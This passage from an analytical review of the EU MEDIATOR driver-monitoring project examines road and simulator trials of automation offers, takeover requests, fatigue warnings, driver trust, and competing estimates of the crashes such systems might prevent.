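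The Swedish study in the Jeep included 13 people who came straight from a night shift, but it offered automation for reasons other than fatigue. One scenario offered it in response to distraction during simulated manual driving, and another because a higher level of automation had just become available on the motorway. If participants did not switch, an experimenter in the back seat told them to.

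| Reason for the switch | Needed telling, simple interface | Needed telling, full interface |
|---|---|---|
| Driver distracted (42 people) | 29 | 24 |
| More automation available (44 people) | 22 | 7 |

The offer helped much more when the road triggered it than when the driver's distraction did. This comparison is rough, because the distraction scenario differed between the two interfaces. With the full interface, but not the simple one, participants had to silence an unpleasant alarm by pressing a green button that kept moving around a screen, and they may have been too busy to notice the offer. But a distracted driver is usually busy with something, so this problem would also arise outside an experiment.

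In questionnaires, participants strongly agreed that they would use automation more if the car proposed it when they were distracted. But in the car, only 18 of the 42 (43%) switched without being told, compared with 37 of the 44 (84%) when automation had just become available. Computer simulations of the decision can cover far more drives than a road trial, but they have to assume how people will respond. Bakos's model gave drivers an 80% chance of accepting any suggestion, which is close to the 84% but nearly twice the 43%. CORDIS lists a separate MEDIATOR simulation study on the accuracy of the system's decisions.

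### Planned and sudden takeovers

The Swedish participants also had to respond when the automation stopped doing some or all of the driving. In the planned change, the simulated Level 3 automation reached the end of its domain and the participant had to switch to Level 2. In the sudden change, Level 2 failed just before a roundabout. The report's scenario numbers for these two events are inconsistent, but according to its summary, the improvement was larger in the planned change.

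On that reading, 21 of just over 40 participants had to be told to make the planned switch with the simple interface, and 8 with the full one. After the sudden failure, 40 had to be told with the simple interface and 32 with the full one. A countdown cannot help with an unpredicted failure. The full interface indicated that the lane markings were poor, whereas the simple one only beeped, but most participants still did not switch to manual mode by themselves. They may have felt little urgency because they knew a professional was driving.

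For the same reason, the study could measure whether participants moved the lever but not how well they would have driven. Their own ratings are a poor substitute, because they rated the takeovers equally safe and comfortable with both interfaces, although far more people needed help with one of them. The full interface made the reason for the planned change clearer, but several participants still could not tell whether they had to act at once or could wait.

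The Volvo drivers did take real control. Their median takeover time was about the same with and without the countdown, but the times varied more without it. If that result holds, the countdown may mainly shorten the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. The evidence is weak because each of the seven drivers made only one drive without the countdown.

### Attempts to restore alertness

Participants in the Jeep rated their sleepiness every five minutes, and an experimenter triggered the fatigue warnings by hand, based on these ratings and a heart-rate estimate. The study therefore tested how people respond to a warning, and only partly whether a car can time one correctly. Neither the ratings nor the heart measurements changed significantly after a warning. Participants grew sleepier at the same pace with both interfaces, but both gave fatigue warnings, so the study could not show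 what would have happened without them.

A second attempt followed about 20 minutes of simulated Level 4 automation, during which participants were free to sleep. Near the end of that period, the car alerted them and moved them to Level 3. Average sleepiness then fell by 0.57 points on the Karolinska scale (0.26 among the shift workers and 0.68 among the others). Fiorentino and colleagues conclude that the alert somewhat reduced fatigue caused by the task but not fatigue caused by lack of sleep.

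This fits the theory that only sleep cures sleepiness, but the data are limited. Only 16 of the 86 drives in the analysis involved a tired driver who received the wake-up message. Reported sleepiness had begun to fall before the message, as the car neared the city and the traffic grew denser. The analysis also found no interaction effects, so the difference between shift workers and the other drivers may be due to chance.

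The heart data are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. After the alert, participants' hearts beat more slowly, and the time between beats varied more. Fiorentino and colleagues describe this as similar to the result for the ratings, but in Lu and colleagues' motorway data, slower and more variable heartbeats went with greater sleepiness. Either the participants were less alert than they reported, or something else, such as relief after a loud alarm, changed their heartbeat.

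### Prevention in the simulator

In MEDIATOR's simulator studies, summarised by Borowsky and colleagues, the benefits were clearer for help that does not depend on detecting an unfit driver. In the fatigue study, the car offered drivers the trivia game described earlier as a preventive measure and alerted them to typical road hazards. The notifications helped drivers whether or not they played the game and, the researchers report, improved safety. The interface was still effective when participants returned a week later, so its benefit was not just a novelty effect.

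The hazard itself triggers a hazard notification, which avoids the difficult step of inferring what the driver has noticed. However, the car has to detect the hazard first, so on a real road notifications would help least with the silent failures that a Level 2 driver is there to catch.

### What wrong triggers cost

A false distraction warning briefly annoys the driver, but repeated ones can damage her trust in all the car's other messages. The Volvo drivers rated MEDIATOR's reliability and their trust in it lower on some of the later drives, when the distraction warnings were active. One complained of both false alarms and missed distractions, and another tested the system by closing their eyes and got no warning. The warnings were probably not the only cause, because the system also shut down several times during those drives. Only three drivers gave usable ratings after drives seven and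 eight.

The drivers seem to have kept some of these judgements separate, since they still considered the time budget reliable when they distrusted the distraction warnings. A car could make this easier by giving the two functions different sounds, as participants in Italy requested.

Some drivers also ignored advice they thought was wrong. One objected to a recommendation to stop using automation on a road that still looked good, and two deliberately kept it on longer than the system advised. One of the two admitted that this usually made driving difficult, which suggests that the advice was often right. This behaviour is a problem for designers because a driver who has ignored several needless takeover requests may also ignore a necessary one.

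On the sixth drive, the researchers set the system to offer automation even for very short stretches, so that takeover requests came more often. Drivers' opinions varied more than on any other drive. Some liked having more automation, and others found the interruptions inappropriate. They also disagreed about the 30-second notice before a takeover: one wanted no more than ten seconds because the countdown beeped so much, while others wanted more notice. An adjustable notice period would help with comfort, but the car would still need a minimum that drivers cannot reduce.

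Manufacturers told Ahlström and colleagues that they doubt the value of warnings even when the detector is right. Tired drivers already know they are tired and often keep driving. Distracted drivers usually look back at the road without a warning. If a warning makes them look and nothing is wrong, they may feel more confident about looking away next time. A short glance away from the road at a bad moment is also dangerous, but the warning would come too late.

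The manufacturers would rather use driver monitoring to suppress needless interventions. Euro NCAP suggests that a forward collision warning should come no later than 1.7 seconds before impact, which gives an inattentive driver time to look up and react. An attentive driver often finds that too early. If the monitor detects that she is watching the road, the car can warn her later, and she has less reason to switch the system off. But a mistake would be more serious in this design, because a monitor that wrongly classed a daydreaming driver as attentive would delay the warning for the person who needs it most.

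### Liking a system and being safer with it

Most of MEDIATOR's strongest results concern participants' opinions of it. In a simulator study at Chemnitz University of Technology, 88% of participants intended to use the system in future cars, and it scored 85 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The Italian participants gave it 76. In Sweden, the median was 73 for both the full and the simple interface.

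The Swedish participants also gave the two interfaces similar scores for trust and acceptance after each trip. When they compared the two directly at the end, 66% trusted the full interface more and 57% thought it was safer. Ratings differed by age. According to the researchers' statistical model, a 25-year-old would score the full interface about 8 points higher for usability than the simple one, and a 55-year-old about 11 points lower. Older participants also found the full interface more work. In Chemnitz, older people gave slightly better ratings than younger ones, but participants there did not compare MEDIATOR with a simpler interface.

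Drivers can like a system and feel well informed by it but still misunderstand their role. The Swedish participants felt more aware of how long they had until their responsibilities changed with the full interface than with the simple one. But they did not give more correct answers when asked which tasks were compulsory and which activities were allowed at each level of automation. They were least sure about Levels 3 and 4, where a mistake about whether they may sleep could be dangerous.

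Trust can even make drivers behave less safely. One of the Volvo drivers said that as trust grew, "I started using my phone sometimes", because the system would warn the driver before the automation ended. But this was Level 2 automation, and the time budget did not predict steering errors. A countdown that would be valuable at Level 3 may therefore encourage unsafe behaviour at Level 2.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* lists greater use of automation among MEDIATOR's safety benefits. Greater use is a benefit only if the automation is safer than the driver it replaces, as Fiorentino and colleagues state. Use also did not grow in the Volvo, where drivers switched automation on less and less often over the ten drives and did not keep it on for longer each time.

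### From less distraction to fewer crashes

None of these trials was large enough to measure crashes, so any estimate of lives or injuries saved depends on further assumptions. CORDIS states that MEDIATOR could reduce distraction by up to 40%. This matches the fall in distraction from 1.12% to 0.67% of the time in the Jeep, so the figure appears to come from 27 people over seven minutes, while someone else drove.

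CORDIS also estimates that the system could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019, assuming it would prevent half of the relevant collisions. If it prevented 10% of them, the number would be about 3,500. The road studies provide no evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

Ahlström and colleagues estimate a much smaller benefit for the same project. They start from a Finnish study, which calculated that perfect Level 3 automation on motorways could affect about 3% of injury crashes if every car had it. Failures of perception or impairment cause about a third of such crashes, so perfect driver monitoring could prevent about 1% of all injury crashes. By contrast, CORDIS notes that distraction plays a part in 5% to 25% of crashes. If 40% less distraction meant 40% fewer of those crashes, that would prevent 2% to 10% of all crashes.

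The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about where monitoring works. Ahlström and colleagues consider only motorway-like conditions, because detectors perform best there. That is probably too strict for an upper limit, since a monitor can also detect a long glance at a phone on a rural road. The higher range is even less credible, because it assumes that every second of distraction is equally dangerous and that the small gain in the Jeep would last for years of ordinary driving.

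The field evidence is better for systems that respond to the traffic around the car. Ahlström and colleagues cite research in which forward collision warnings reduced front-to-rear crashes by 27% and front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 20%. Low-speed automatic braking reduced them by 43% and 45% respectively. Braking probably has the larger effect because it does not depend on the driver's response. These systems already prevent some of the crashes that distraction and fatigue would otherwise cause, and it is unknown how many of the rest a driver monitor would prevent by intervening earlier.

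The EU's requirement for distraction warnings in all new cars will eventually provide much more data. Simply comparing these cars with older ones would be misleading, because newer cars also tend to brake and protect their occupants better. A fairer test would compare similar cars with and without the warnings and record how often drivers switch the warnings off.
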